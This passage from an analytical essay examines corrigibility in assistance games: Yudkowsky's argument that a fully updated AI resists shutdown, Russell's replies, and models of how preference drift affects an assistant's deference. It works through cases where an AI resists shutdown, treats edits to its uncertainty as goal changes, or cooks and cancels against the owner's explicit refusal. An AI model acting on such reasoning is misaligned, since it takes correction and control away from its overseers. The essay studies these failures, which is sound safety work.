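Invented numbers show how this can favour shutdown. Suppose the AI would achieve 100 by pursuing the right function, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by splitting its efforts evenly, whichever function is right. People without the AI would achieve 60. The AI then prefers shutdown, although it is much more capable than they are. Any compromise gets worse as the number of candidate functions grows and as they have less in common. With ten equally likely functions, an even split would be worth only 10. The argument can fail if there are only two candidates and both are easy to satisfy. For example, if people want either paperclips or staples, a universe filled half with each is probably better, on average, than anything people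 would do themselves.

Yudkowsky objects that this list leaves out an option. The AI could avoid being shut down, gather more evidence about which function is right, and only then act. Suppose it expects to identify the right function with 90% probability and to lose 5 points through the delay. Staying on is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, well above 60. Any probability above 65% would make staying on worth more than 60.

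The AI can make this calculation before it has learned anything. It can't predict which function it will settle on, because if it could, it would have settled on that one already. But it can predict that it will settle on one, and that shutdown today would prevent everything it could do afterwards. So it resists shutdown now, while still quite unsure what people want. Arbital extends the argument to attempts to edit the AI's uncertainty, for example by adding a fourth candidate function. An AI that expects to do well by its current three will treat the edit like any other change to its goal.

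This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which gives the robot a positive incentive to defer only if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person. In the example, staying on is worth 85, against 60 for switching off, whether the right function is U₂ or U₃. The AI is uncertain about θ but certain that people would be worse off without the AI, so it believes that anyone who presses the button is making a mistake.

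Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to Yudkowsky in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell applies the off-switch game to "do nothing, keep observing" as he would to any other action. If there is any chance that people would object to the action, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI has reason to let them decide. If the action is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem.

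This is a good answer for an assistant that only wants to sit in the kitchen and watch. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example observes so that it can act later, and a plan to observe for a while and then reshape the world could do harm. By Russell's reasoning, an AI that took the possible harm seriously would ask permission for the whole plan. To take it seriously, the AI's starting beliefs must include some possibility in which the plan is bad, and in Yudkowsky's example they don't.

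Russell also emphasised that an assistance agent begins with a weak prior and converges gradually, acting cautiously along the way. Yudkowsky answered that the agent will stop exploring long before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth collecting, and it can predict when that will happen.

### Whether the refusal does any harm

A defender of assistance games can accept that a fully updated agent would refuse to be shut down but deny that this is a problem. If the person's real preferences are among the candidates and the agent has identified them correctly, then the 85 and the 60 measure what she wants. The agent is right to refuse, because shutdown would be bad for her. Similarly, we don't think parents fail a furious toddler by staying when the child tells them to leave home for good.

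An agent with a long future also has a strong reason to learn the preference correctly before acting on it. For an assistant with ten years of work ahead, a week spent only watching takes up about 0.2% of its time, so the week is worthwhile if what the assistant learns improves the rest of its work by more than that. The long future also makes shutdown look worse to the assistant, which is reassuring only if it has learned the preference correctly.

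*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that losing deference may be fine if the AI has learned someone's preferences perfectly, but that it is a problem if the AI has a bad model. Once such an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate won't change that belief.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and listens carefully to people on that subject. When people try to shut it down, it asks what their favourite colour is, they say red, and it has nothing more to learn from them. Russell objected that an AI could reach this state only if its designers gave zero probability to everything people might want other than paperclips. He added that if the prior omitted people's true preferences but included something 0.1% different,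 people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

The 99.9% figure rests on the assumption that a utility function close to a person's own also leads to an outcome close to her best. It may not, because two functions can agree about nearly every situation that has ever come up and still disagree completely about which possible world is best. A powerful optimiser pursues whichever reachable world its function ranks highest. Yudkowsky holds that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up with an average far from what people value. He also grants that with a perfect rule the AI would be safe without being correctable. But if the designers had left out even one line of code, the AI would stop them from adding it later.

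In a small-scale test, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that lacked features the person cared about, and others a model with extra features she didn't care about. The robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, and still reached the full autonomy advantage in the end. Those with missing features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues write, "The autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." The robots with missing features had been uncertain about θ from the start, but this didn't protect the person because the possibilities they considered left out things she cared about.

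Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds and checks whether it would have taken the same action after estimating θ from that order alone. If its model has the right features, the two actions nearly always match, because some θ fits almost any single order. If they differ too often, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The remedy worked because the designers had added a rule for when to distrust the estimate that didn't depend on the robot's uncertainty within its model.

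The robot's model of the person can also be wrong, and how well the robot then does may depend on how it estimates θ. If it picks the value that best explains her orders, a wrong assumption about β doesn't change its actions, because it only rescales the estimate. The same mistake can lead the theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its whole belief, to choose the wrong action.

Errors that change over time may be harder to allow for. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a robot that watches someone who is still learning to get what she wants. In one version of their model, her average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks to zero. In the other, she settles into the usual pattern of occasional small mistakes. They prove guarantees for several ways of inferring her preferences and show that none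 is possible in other cases. Milli and colleagues' theorem assumes a consistent estimate, so it may not apply to someone who is still learning.

Designers therefore still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer if it had unlimited evidence. Many people were interested in corrigibility because it might have removed that need. Uncertainty about θ only postpones it. The delay could still be very valuable if the AI has so much left to learn that the limit is far off, and if researchers improve their models of human error in the meantime.

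It is also unclear how anyone would build such an agent. An assistance game specifies what a helpful agent would do, but not how to build one. Astral Codex Ten reports MIRI's complaint that modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which rewards good results and has no natural place to insert a belief about human preferences. Russell thinks this applies only to systems built on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built is a modest example of such a combination.

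### Uncertainty that the person cannot resolve

If learning ends deference, a designer might try to prevent the learning by making the AI believe that it could never learn from observation which utility function is right. The AI would then stay uncertain permanently.

Arbital explains why this fails. The AI had a reason to accept shutdown because it believed that people's behaviour tracks the right function. If it does, the AI can learn which function is right by watching them. If their behaviour is uninformative because what they do is fairly good under every remaining candidate, the AI can probably find something even better under all of them, so it doesn't need people. If their behaviour has nothing to do with the right function, letting them decide is no better than choosing at random.

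An AI with uncertainty that it can't resolve will eventually act on the average,

U = Σᵢ P(i) Uᵢ,

where P(i) is the probability it gives to candidate i after collecting all the evidence there is. It then behaves exactly like an AI with a single known goal. Suppose an assistant gives even odds to two accounts of what a dinner is worth to its owner, 10 or −4, and nothing she could say or do would help it decide between them. It will treat the dinner as worth 3 and serve it.

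The amount of uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to how deferential an assistant will be. Let h stand for everything that the owner's decision could reveal to it. The variance of its belief about an action's value U_a splits into two parts:

Var(U_a) = Var(E[U_a | h]) + E[Var(U_a | h)].

Only the uncertainty that the owner can resolve, Var(E[U_a | h]), contributes to the incentive to defer, Δ. For example, an action might be worth 1 on average, with a total variance of 4, normally distributed beliefs and an owner who decides as well as h allows. The assistant is equally unsure of the action's value however much of the variance she can resolve, but Δ is 0.396 if she can resolve all of it, 0.083 if she can resolve a quarter, and zero if she can resolve none.

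A comment on another LessWrong post, *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, notes that replacing a known reward function with a distribution over reward functions makes a difference only while there is still information to gain.

The off-switch paper warned that even resolvable uncertainty isn't enough to keep the assistant deferential if it can resolve that uncertainty without deferring. The assistant must be able to learn something from her decision that it couldn't have found out in time without leaving the decision to her.

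One solution Arbital suggests is to build an AI that expects its own conclusions to be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including that people want to shut it down. But an AI that sees people reaching for the shutdown button can take this into account, and will then trust its revised conclusion. Arbital compares the belief the AI would need to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses, so any decision he makes turns out to be wrong. No one has turned this comparison into a working design.

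### Whether endless deference makes sense

Some people think it is absurd to want an agent that defers for ever. The argument came up in the comments on Jeremy Gillen's post *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), which is mainly about whether engineers can make an AI safe by fixing one flaw after another. A commenter described an AI that does something its user dislikes, hears "Never do that again!" and revises its model of what people want, and said that this was surely corrigibility. Gillen replied that the behaviour is corrigible but the mechanism isn't, "because it stops being corrigible after some number of updates".

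The commenter disagreed, because a good Bayesian never stops updating. If the sun failed to rise a few mornings in a row, people would revise their beliefs about sunrises, however many they had seen. Likewise, an AI that was sure what people wanted should start looking for a hypothesis it had missed if it received 30 bits of evidence against that belief, a coincidence of about one in a billion. But no rational agent could let people reverse themselves indefinitely without ever concluding that they were confused or lying. The commenter argued that if corrigibility requires this, it is logically impossible and should be called "unreasonably-unlimited corrigibility".

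The commenter is right that more evidence can always outweigh a finite amount. But although the average change in a Bayesian's confidence is zero, a very confident one is usually much more likely to see a small rise than a larger fall. The commenter wrongly inferred from the zero average that it has a 50% chance of becoming less confident at its next update.

Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that its owner likes mild food, and her orders match her taste three times out of four. The chance that she orders something mild tonight is 74.5%, and that would raise the assistant's confidence to 99.7%. If she orders something spicy instead, its confidence falls to 97.1%. If wrongly cooking mild food is as bad as wrongly cooking spicy food, the assistant should cook mild food whichever she orders. It keeps updating every night, as the commenter says it should, but her orders no longer affect what she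 gets. Gillen's objection to the mechanism is about this loss of influence. Enough evidence would eventually restore her influence, but that doesn't much help someone who needs to stop the assistant tonight.

Whether endless deference is possible depends on where the deference comes from. Designers could, without contradiction, rank the shutdown instruction above all the agent's other goals, as Benavoli and colleagues propose. The commenter's argument applies to an agent that defers because it is uncertain about a fixed fact that people's behaviour reveals, since the agent can't go on learning the same fact for ever.

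An assistant that treats its owner's preferences as fixed can misread her when they change. When the evidence turns against the commenter's AI, one hypothesis it considers is "Maybe what humans value just changed". A model with a fixed θ excludes that hypothesis, so the more often an owner reverses herself, the less attention she seems to deserve. An assistant whose model includes preference drift can treat the same reversals as evidence that her preferences have changed.

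Drift also avoids Arbital's dilemma, at least in part. The owner's behavior this week is good evidence of what she wants this week, so the assistant has a reason to pay attention to her. It is weaker evidence of what she will want in June, so the assistant can't learn everything now and do without her afterwards. Drift alone doesn't guarantee that the assistant would let her switch it off, because it could stay on and keep watching her. Whether it would let her depends partly on how much new uncertainty builds up between decisions and how quickly the assistant can resolve it.

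## What drift does to the assistant's uncertainty

Each observation of a person reduces the assistant's uncertainty about her preferences, but the uncertainty grows again as those preferences change. Engineers face the same problem when they track a moving ship from noisy radar readings. Their standard tool, the Kalman filter, gives the level of uncertainty at which the two effects balance.

### Where the uncertainty settles

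Let θ_t measure how much the owner likes spicy food in week t. Each week the assistant gets one reading of θ_t, with random noise of variance r. From week to week, θ changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. Suppose that the assistant knows q and r, and that all the random quantities are normally distributed.

If q is zero, her taste never changes. The precision of a belief is 1 divided by its variance, and each independent reading adds 1/r to the precision. After n readings, the variance is therefore roughly r/n. *Bayesian learning* (Baley and Veldkamp, 2022), a survey of how economists model belief formation, gives the same result for any fixed trait.

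If q is positive, the assistant's variance changes twice a week. Let P be the variance before the week's reading and V the variance after it.

1. The reading adds precision, so 1/V = 1/P + 1/r, which gives V = Pr/(P + r).
2. The drift adds variance, so next week's P is V + q.

The uncertainty has settled when P is the same from week to week:

P = Pr/(P + r) + q.

Multiplying both sides by P + r and cancelling Pr leaves P² − qP − qr = 0. The positive solution is

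P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2, with V = P − q.

For example, let q be 0.04 and r be 1. The square root is then 0.402, so P is about 0.221 and V about 0.181. Each reading removes the 0.04 of variance that a week of drift adds. The table compares this assistant with one whose owner's preferences never change, if both start with a variance of 4.

| Weekly readings | Variance if her taste is fixed | Variance if q = 0.04 |
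|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.237 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.188 |
| 52 | 0.019 | 0.181 |
| 520 | 0.002 | 0.181 |

After ten years, the assistant with the changing owner is about as uncertain as if it had seen five or six readings of a fixed taste. The latest reading gets 18% of the weight in its estimate, and each reading's weight halves about every three and a half weeks. If the owner goes away for ten weeks and the assistant learns nothing about her, the variance rises from 0.181 to 0.581.

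A random walk can eventually reach any extreme, which is unrealistic for most tastes. Baley and Veldkamp's version of the filter also covers a quantity that tends to return to its usual level. It multiplies θ by a number ρ, at most 1, before each random change. With ρ at 0.9 and everything else as before, V settles at about 0.122. Uncertainty is lower than with a random walk because the assistant knows roughly where her taste will return, but the uncertainty never disappears.

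In all these cases, the variance depends on q, r and ρ, not on the readings themselves. A very surprising dinner order changes the assistant's estimate but doesn't make the assistant any less sure of the new one. This follows from the normal distributions and doesn't hold when preferences change by rare jumps.

### Better evidence

If the assistant watches continuously instead of once a week, P and V become equal and the variance settles at √(qr), where q and r are now rates per unit of time. With the numbers above, that is 0.2. *Linear filtering with fractional noises* (Afterman, Chigansky and colleagues, 2019) gives the general formula.

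Suppose an upgrade cuts r, the noise variance of the assistant's readings, to a hundredth of its former value. If the owner's preference were fixed, the assistant's variance after a given number of readings would also fall to a hundredth. Under drift, the long-run variance √(qr) falls only to a tenth, so drift slows the loss of uncertainty. But the variance still approaches zero as r does, however fast the owner's preference changes. Drift therefore keeps uncertainty from vanishing as readings accumulate, but does much less to preserve it as the readings become more accurate.

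Even if weekly readings are nearly perfect, the assistant becomes uncertain again between them. With r at 0.01, its uncertainty is 0.048 just before a reading (P) and 0.008 just after (V), so it is uncertain on Sunday night and almost certain after Monday's dinner. P can never fall below q, because the assistant hasn't yet seen what changed since its last reading. An assistant with access to her messages, purchases and tone of voice might take readings so often that her preferences could hardly change between them.

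### Change that follows a pattern

A person's tastes can keep changing without keeping the assistant uncertain. Suppose the owner likes salt a little less each year, along a straight line. The assistant has only two fixed numbers to learn, the line's starting point and its slope. The assistant's variance about her current taste falls as roughly 4r/n, which is four times the variance for a constant taste but still goes to zero. If she wants stews in winter and salads in summer, in a smooth yearly cycle, the assistant has three numbers to learn (the average, the size of the swing and its timing), and its variance after several full years is about 3r/n.

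Only change that the assistant can't forecast adds to q, so changes due to ageing or the seasons don't count as drift here once it has learned their pattern.

Real change may be partly predictable. Afterman and colleagues study fractional Brownian motion, in which a recent movement tends either to continue or to reverse. They prove that the error still settles at a limit, and that this limit falls faster with better readings when the movement is smoother. With ordinary drift, a hundredfold cut in noise reduces the variance tenfold. By their formula, the same cut reduces it about nineteenfold if the drift has strong trends (a persistence parameter of 0.9, where 0.5 is an ordinary random walk) and less than fivefold if the drift tends to reverse itself (0.25).

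### People still discovering what they like

Apparent drift ends once a person has found out what she likes, as with the newcomer to tea and coffee. Until then, her exploration can help the assistant learn faster than it would from someone who already knew what she liked.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows this with a person who can take one of two actions and then receives an apple or a banana. In the extreme case, the fruit is random whichever action she takes. If she knows this, she has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. If she doesn't know it yet, she will repeat an action that gave her the fruit she likes and abandon one that didn't, so an observer who sees both the fruit and her next action can infer her preference.

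But the observer has to model the person as still learning. In a simulated grid world, observers began by giving each of 25 possible preferences a 4% probability. An observer who wrongly assumed that the person had already finished learning still gave the true preference barely more than 4% after 181 demonstrations. Observers who allowed for learning usually did much better, even when they were wrong about the details of how the person learned.

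An assistant that treats discovery as permanent drift, by contrast, stays too uncertain. Its variance remains at 0.181 after the owner has made up her mind, although her behaviour justifies a much smaller one. It could correct this by estimating q from her behaviour, if it can tell drift from noise.

Even when a person's preferences are fixed, some uncertainty about them can remain after learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an observer knows only that a person's average shortfall against her best option shrinks to zero, no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values every option. The observer can still learn which option is best by predicting that she wants whatever she chose last time. If she settles on thrillers, the observer learns that she likes them most, but may never learn whether she hates musicals or likes them almost as much. That uncertainty makes no difference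 to an assistant that only has to pick her favourite film.

### Change that doesn't affect the decision

The same is true of drift in preferences that have no bearing on the choice at hand. To choose between two dinners in Milli and colleagues' model of weighted features, the assistant needs only the difference in their values. If its beliefs about the weights are independent, the variance of that difference is

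Σᵢ dᵢ² Vᵢ,

where dᵢ is how much the dinners differ in feature i and Vᵢ is the assistant's variance about the weight on that feature.

Suppose one dinner has one more unit of chilli than the other and a tenth of a unit more garnish. The owner's liking for chilli is fixed, so the assistant eventually learns it. Her liking for garnish drifts, so the assistant's estimate of it keeps a variance of 0.181. This adds 0.1² × 0.181, or about 0.002, to the variance of the comparison between the dinners. Changes in her taste in music would add nothing, even if they happened every week, because the dinners don't differ in music.

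*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values a person considers highly important are generally much more stable than those she considers less important. Personality traits did not follow this pattern. If the preferences an assistant learns behave like values in this respect, it could become nearly certain about what matters most to its owner while remaining unsure about the rest.

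### Gradual drift and rare jumps

The random walk spreads change evenly over time, but many changes in people's lives come all at once. *Firm Uncertainty Cycles and the Propagation of Nominal Shocks* (Baley and Blanco, 2019) models firms whose productivity undergoes small continual changes and rare large ones. A firm knows when a large change has happened, for example because its managers have been replaced, but not whether the change will help or hurt. Its uncertainty jumps, falls as it learns, and jumps again at the next large change. A household assistant that heard about a new baby or a diabetes diagnosis could react the same way.

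They also prove that the long-run average of the firm's squared uncertainty depends only on the total variance of the changes, not on how it is split between small and large ones. Average uncertainty can't exceed the square root of average squared uncertainty, so for the same total variance, jumps leave a firm less uncertain on average than gradual drift does.

In the weekly example, one jump with a variance of 4 every hundred weeks adds as much variance in the long run as gradual drift with a q of 0.04. Between jumps, however, her taste is fixed and the assistant learns it. The variance of the assistant's estimate is about 0.04 half a year after a jump and about 0.01 just before the next one. It averages roughly 0.05 over the hundred weeks, compared with 0.181 under gradual drift.

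All this assumes that the assistant knows when a jump occurs. Suppose instead that the owner likes either mild or spicy food, that her taste has a 1% chance of flipping each week without warning, and that her weekly order matches her taste 90% of the time. After a long run of mild orders, the assistant begins each week 98.9% sure that she wants mild food. If her taste then flips, the assistant is still 98.9% sure, but wrong. When she orders something spicy, its confidence that she likes mild food falls only to 91%. That confidence falls to about 50% after a second spicy order, and after a third the assistant is 90% sure that she likes spicy food.

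The assistant reasons correctly throughout, because weeks like this one are rare. But it becomes more uncertain only after she has changed and her orders have contradicted it. Under gradual drift, it is always uncertain, even before she shows any sign of having changed.

The two kinds of change also call for different ways of learning. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) study how a seller should set prices when demand changes. If the changes are smooth, their seller gives less weight to older sales. If the changes come in bursts, the seller repeatedly tests whether one has occurred.

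### When learning stops and starts again

Economists have asked more generally when people stop learning about a changing world. In a well-known model, people take turns choosing between two goods. Each person sees all earlier choices and gets a private signal that is right with probability α, where α is between one half and one. If the better good never changes, the earlier choices eventually outweigh any single signal. From then on, everyone makes the same choice regardless of her own signal, so later people learn nothing from that choice. This is called an informational cascade, and learning stops permanently, even if everyone has settled on the worse good.

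Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, add a probability ε that the better good changes after each choice. They prove that:

- every cascade ends after a finite number of choices, as long as ε is strictly between 0 and 1;
- a cascade on a single good is certain to arise at some point if ε is below α(1 − α), and can't arise otherwise;
- a cascade in which people alternate between the goods is certain to arise if ε is above 1 − α(1 − α), and can't arise otherwise;
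- no cascade ever arises if ε is between 1/4 and 3/4, however good the signals are, because α(1 − α) is never more than 1/4.

A cascade can end without new evidence, because the old evidence becomes less relevant with each choice until a private signal can outweigh it again. If signals are right 70% of the time and the better good changes 2% of the time, the paper's formula implies that a cascade can last for at most 13 choices. If the better good changes almost every time, the changes are easy to predict, so old information keeps nearly all its value. Frequent change therefore preserves uncertainty only if it is also hard to predict.

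People in this model receive signals without giving anything up, whereas a monopolist learning about demand has to try out prices, some of which lose money. As Moscarini and colleagues point out, change makes new information more valuable immediately but less valuable in the long term, because it will soon be out of date.

Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, analyse a monopolist whose demand curve switches at random. Under the best policy, the monopolist either experiments boldly and tracks demand well, or experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually becomes "trapped" in using only some of the available prices. Which policy is best depends on how heavily the monopolist discounts the future and how often demand switches, and a small change in either can change the best policy from one to the other.

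Slow change doesn't guarantee accurate tracking either. *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run* (Rustichini and Wolinsky, 1992) finds that even when demand changes at a negligible rate, a monopolist that discounts the future departs from the fully informed policy a non-negligible share of the time. An assistant that has to bother its owner to learn anything could be in a similar position. Its lasting uncertainty would then depend on how much evidence it thought worth collecting, as well as on how fast her preferences changed.

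### How fast measured preferences change

Psychologists have measured how stable people's values are by giving them the same questionnaire years apart. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed adults from 2008 to 2020 and tracked how they ranked against each other in the importance they gave to values such as security, benevolence and power. The average correlation between surveys one year apart was about 0.54, where 1 would mean that nobody changed rank. Over the full twelve years it was 0.44.

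If real change had brought the correlation down to 0.54 in one year, it would have been almost zero after twelve. Most of the drop must therefore come from noise in the answers. A rough model treats each answer as a slowly changing value plus fresh noise. When the model is fitted to the one-year and twelve-year correlations, noise accounts for about 45% of the variance in answers, and the underlying values have a correlation of 0.98 from one year to the next. The model also predicts a three-year correlation of 0.52, close to the observed 0.525. The ratio of q to r is about 0.04 per year, the same as in the worked example, except that readings are a year apart instead of a week.

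The rate of drift probably falls with age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports on Germans who were 21 on average in 1990. For values about tradition and security, the correlation between successive surveys rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.72 by the time the participants were in their mid to late forties.

Evidence from behaviour may be noisier than evidence from questionnaires. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures of people's willingness to take risks, with 579,114 respondents. They estimated that 61% of the variation between people was more than random error when people described their own attitude to risk, and 25% when they chose between gambles or did similar tasks. Relative to the preference being measured, the noise is nearly five times as large in these tasks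 as in people's descriptions of themselves. Since lasting variance grows with the square root of r, an assistant that learned only from such choices would settle at about twice the variance of one that asked. Bagaïni and colleagues also found little agreement between the different kinds of measure, so the two assistants might not be tracking the same preference.

If an assistant tracked the values in the twelve-year study with one questionnaire a year, the variance of its estimate would settle at about 14% of the variance between people. With evidence of the same quality every week, the variance would be a little over 2%, and the assistant's typical error would be about 15% of the typical difference between people. These are rough estimates. An assistant that misread its owner in the same way every week would learn less than this from each new reading, and rankings don't show changes that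 everyone goes through together. Tastes in food may well drift faster than broad values, but they would have to drift nearly fifty times as fast for weekly readings this noisy to leave as much uncertainty as in the worked example.

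## When lasting uncertainty leads to deference and when it does not

A person whose tastes keep changing can keep an assistant uncertain indefinitely. But in the off-switch game, the assistant defers only if its uncertainty outweighs her mistakes and the trouble of asking her, so lasting uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference.

No published game seems to have both an off switch and drifting preferences. Benavoli and colleagues leave repeated play to future work. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the off-switch game to many rounds, but the value of each action stays fixed. One can still put the steady-state variance into the one-round game, but the resulting numbers are only illustrations because the inputs are invented.

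The answers also depend on whether the owner's present or later preferences count. The calculations assume real-time reward, which judges each moment by the preferences she holds at that moment. Other objectives would give different answers.

### How often the owner can be wrong

Suppose a curry is worth θ_t to the owner this week, and the assistant expects it to be worth μ, which is above zero. If the assistant asks, she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the curry is good or bad for her. Asking beats cooking at once if

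(1 − ε) E[loss avoided] > ε E[gain forgone].

The loss avoided is −θ_t when the curry would be bad, and the gain forgone is θ_t when it would be good. Each is 0 otherwise. This is Wängberg and colleagues' condition with the same error rate for both kinds of mistake.

With a drift variance q of 0.04 and an evidence noise r of 1, the assistant's variance before each week's reading settles at 0.221. If μ is 1, there is a 1.7% chance that she would dislike the curry. The expected loss avoided is 0.0028 and the expected gain forgone is 1.0028, so the assistant stops deferring once her error rate passes about 0.28%, or one answer in 360. Raising q 25-fold, to 1, raises this error limit to about 12%.

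The table gives the highest error rate at which the assistant still defers, depending on how much it expects her to like the meal. The second column is for an owner whose taste never changes, after a year of weekly readings.

| Expected value of the meal | Fixed taste | q = 0.04 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 21% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 6% | 27% |
| 1 | below 0.0001% | 0.28% | 12% |
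| 2 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | 1.5% |

Drift keeps the assistant far more deferential than a fixed taste does. But at the slower rate, it mostly protects the owner's say over meals the assistant was unsure about anyway. When the assistant is confident, it stops deferring even to an owner who makes fewer errors than any real person would. This matters because an off switch is most useful when the assistant is confident and wrong.

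Like Rob with the hotel, the assistant may also override a refusal it has already heard. If she errs 1% of the time and says no to the curry worth 1 on average, the assistant believes there is a 63% chance that she really doesn't want it. It cooks the curry anyway, because on average she would lose only 0.17 if she dislikes it and gain 1.02 if she likes it.

The harm is small because gradual drift rarely changes her preferences much. The possibility of a rare, severe change would increase deference more. If there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance that she had developed an allergy since last week, making the curry worth −20, the limit would rise from 0.28% to 2.2%, but only if the assistant's model included that possibility.

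As in the hotel example, the limit is less strict if most of her errors concern choices she hardly cares about. If the errors come from normally distributed noise in her judgement, with q = 0.04 and μ = 1, the assistant defers as long as the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.21. At that level, she decides wrongly about 1.8% of the time.

That is still a demanding standard. In the same example, the evidence from her weekly behaviour has noise with a standard deviation of 1. It would be odd if she chose her dinners that erratically but pressed the off switch with almost perfect precision. If her refusals are as noisy as the rest of her behaviour, the assistant defers about this curry only if q is above roughly 0.61, about fifteen times the drift in the example.

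The assistant could reduce the effect of her errors by asking again, though this would not help with an error she makes every time. If it asked three times and went with the majority, and her mistakes were independent, she could err 3.1% of the time before deference ended. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. As the person's error rate rises, the robot first asks for confirmation more often. It then asks less often because she becomes more likely to withhold confirmation from a correct command by mistake.

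Asking also takes up her time. Even if she never errs, asking about the curry gains only 0.0028 on average, so it isn't worth it if the interruption bothers her by more than 0.3% of the meal's value. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes the alternative, a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion.

An assistant may therefore fail to ask for two reasons, and its behavior doesn't show which one applies until she tries to stop it. If it keeps quiet only to save her trouble, it will still stop when she tells it to, because she has already taken the trouble to speak. But if it doesn't ask because it distrusts her answers, it will ignore the order as well.

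Finally, the assistant may have other ways to find out what she wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference therefore depends on how the assistant gets its information. If the assistant sees the week's reading before deciding whether to ask, its variance is 0.181 instead of 0.221, and the limit on her error rate drops from 0.28% to 0.13%.

### Decisions whose consequences come later

Dinner is a favourable case for deference because the owner eats it within the hour. With a freezer full of meat, as with Alice's trip, the owner's tastes may change before the consequences arrive, and under real-time reward only her later tastes count.

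Suppose her taste for something varies around an average of zero, with a long-run variance of 1. Each week a share ρ of its distance from the average carries over, and new random change makes up the rest. With r at 1, the assistant's variance before a reading then settles at √(1 − ρ²). If its current estimate is also zero, acting and doing nothing are both worth nothing on average. Letting her decide now about something that arrives in k weeks is worth

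0.399 × ρ^k × (1 − ρ²)^(1/4).

The last factor is the standard deviation of the assistant's belief about her present taste, which grows as her taste becomes less persistent. The factor ρ^k is the share of her present taste that will survive until the consequences arrive, and it shrinks. (The number 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at zero.)

| Consequences arrive | ρ = 0.999 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.953 | ρ = 0.5 |
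|---|---|---|---|---|
| at once | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.220 | 0.371 |
| in 1 week | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.209 | 0.186 |
| in 5 weeks | 0.084 | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.012 |
| in 20 weeks | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

If the consequences are immediate, more drift always makes her decision more valuable. With any delay, more drift raises that value up to a point and then lowers it. The value is highest when ρ² = 2k/(2k + 1), where ρ is persistence and k is the delay in weeks, so for a five-week delay the best persistence is about 0.953. At that level, her decision today will disagree with her taste five weeks later about 31% of the time. At a persistence of 0.5, they disagree 49% of the time, which is close to chance.

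*The Off-Switch Game* compares a shutdown unrelated to the plan's value to a lightning strike. An order based on a taste that will have vanished by the time it matters tells the assistant little more about that value. The owner still knows her present taste better than the assistant does, but that knowledge is almost irrelevant to the decision. In Garber and colleagues' terms, her private information is nearly redundant. When it is fully redundant, the assistant can act without her and lose nothing.

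A person's decision can even be misleading about what she will want later. Someone who refuses chicken because she had it yesterday may be especially keen on it next week. According to the off-switch paper's Theorem 2, the robot should never defer if the person becomes less likely, on average, to approve an action as its value rises. An assistant that understood her could still learn a lot from the refusal, and would treat it as a reason to buy chicken for next week.

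So far the assistant has had no opinion of its own. If it expects her to like something in the long run, delay can make it overrule her even though she judges her present taste perfectly. Suppose her average taste is 1 instead of 0, the assistant's current estimate is also 1, and ρ is 0.953. When she refuses, the assistant infers that the thing is worth about −0.22 to her at the moment. But it expects her dislike to fade and the thing to be worth about 0.04 to her in five weeks, so it treats her refusal as a mistake even though it was correct when she made it.

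In this example, the assistant lets her decide about anything that arrives within four weeks and overrules her from the fifth week on. With a persistence of 0.99 it defers for up to ten weeks, and with 0.999 for up to forty. With 0.5 it won't defer even about things that arrive a week later. More persistent tastes keep her decisions relevant for longer but leave the assistant little doubt for them to resolve. At a persistence of 0.999, deferring gains it less than a ten-millionth of the expected value, so it would stop deferring if there were even a tiny chance that she would make a mistake.

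For example, an owner who has just eaten a large lunch might tell the assistant to cancel next week's grocery delivery. She has done this before, and nine times out of ten she regretted it when the fridge was empty. If the delivery is worth 10 to her when she wants it and −5 when she doesn't, the assistant expects it to be worth 8.5, so it doesn't cancel. It would still obey her if she refused a second pudding, because that instruction is about what she wants now.

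She might reasonably object that she wants her orders followed, however she will feel next week. That is also a present preference, and real-time reward includes it. If being overruled upsets her by more than 8.5, the assistant should cancel the groceries. But then it obeys because she minds being overruled, not because it is uncertain about food, and it would stop obeying if the groceries mattered more to her.

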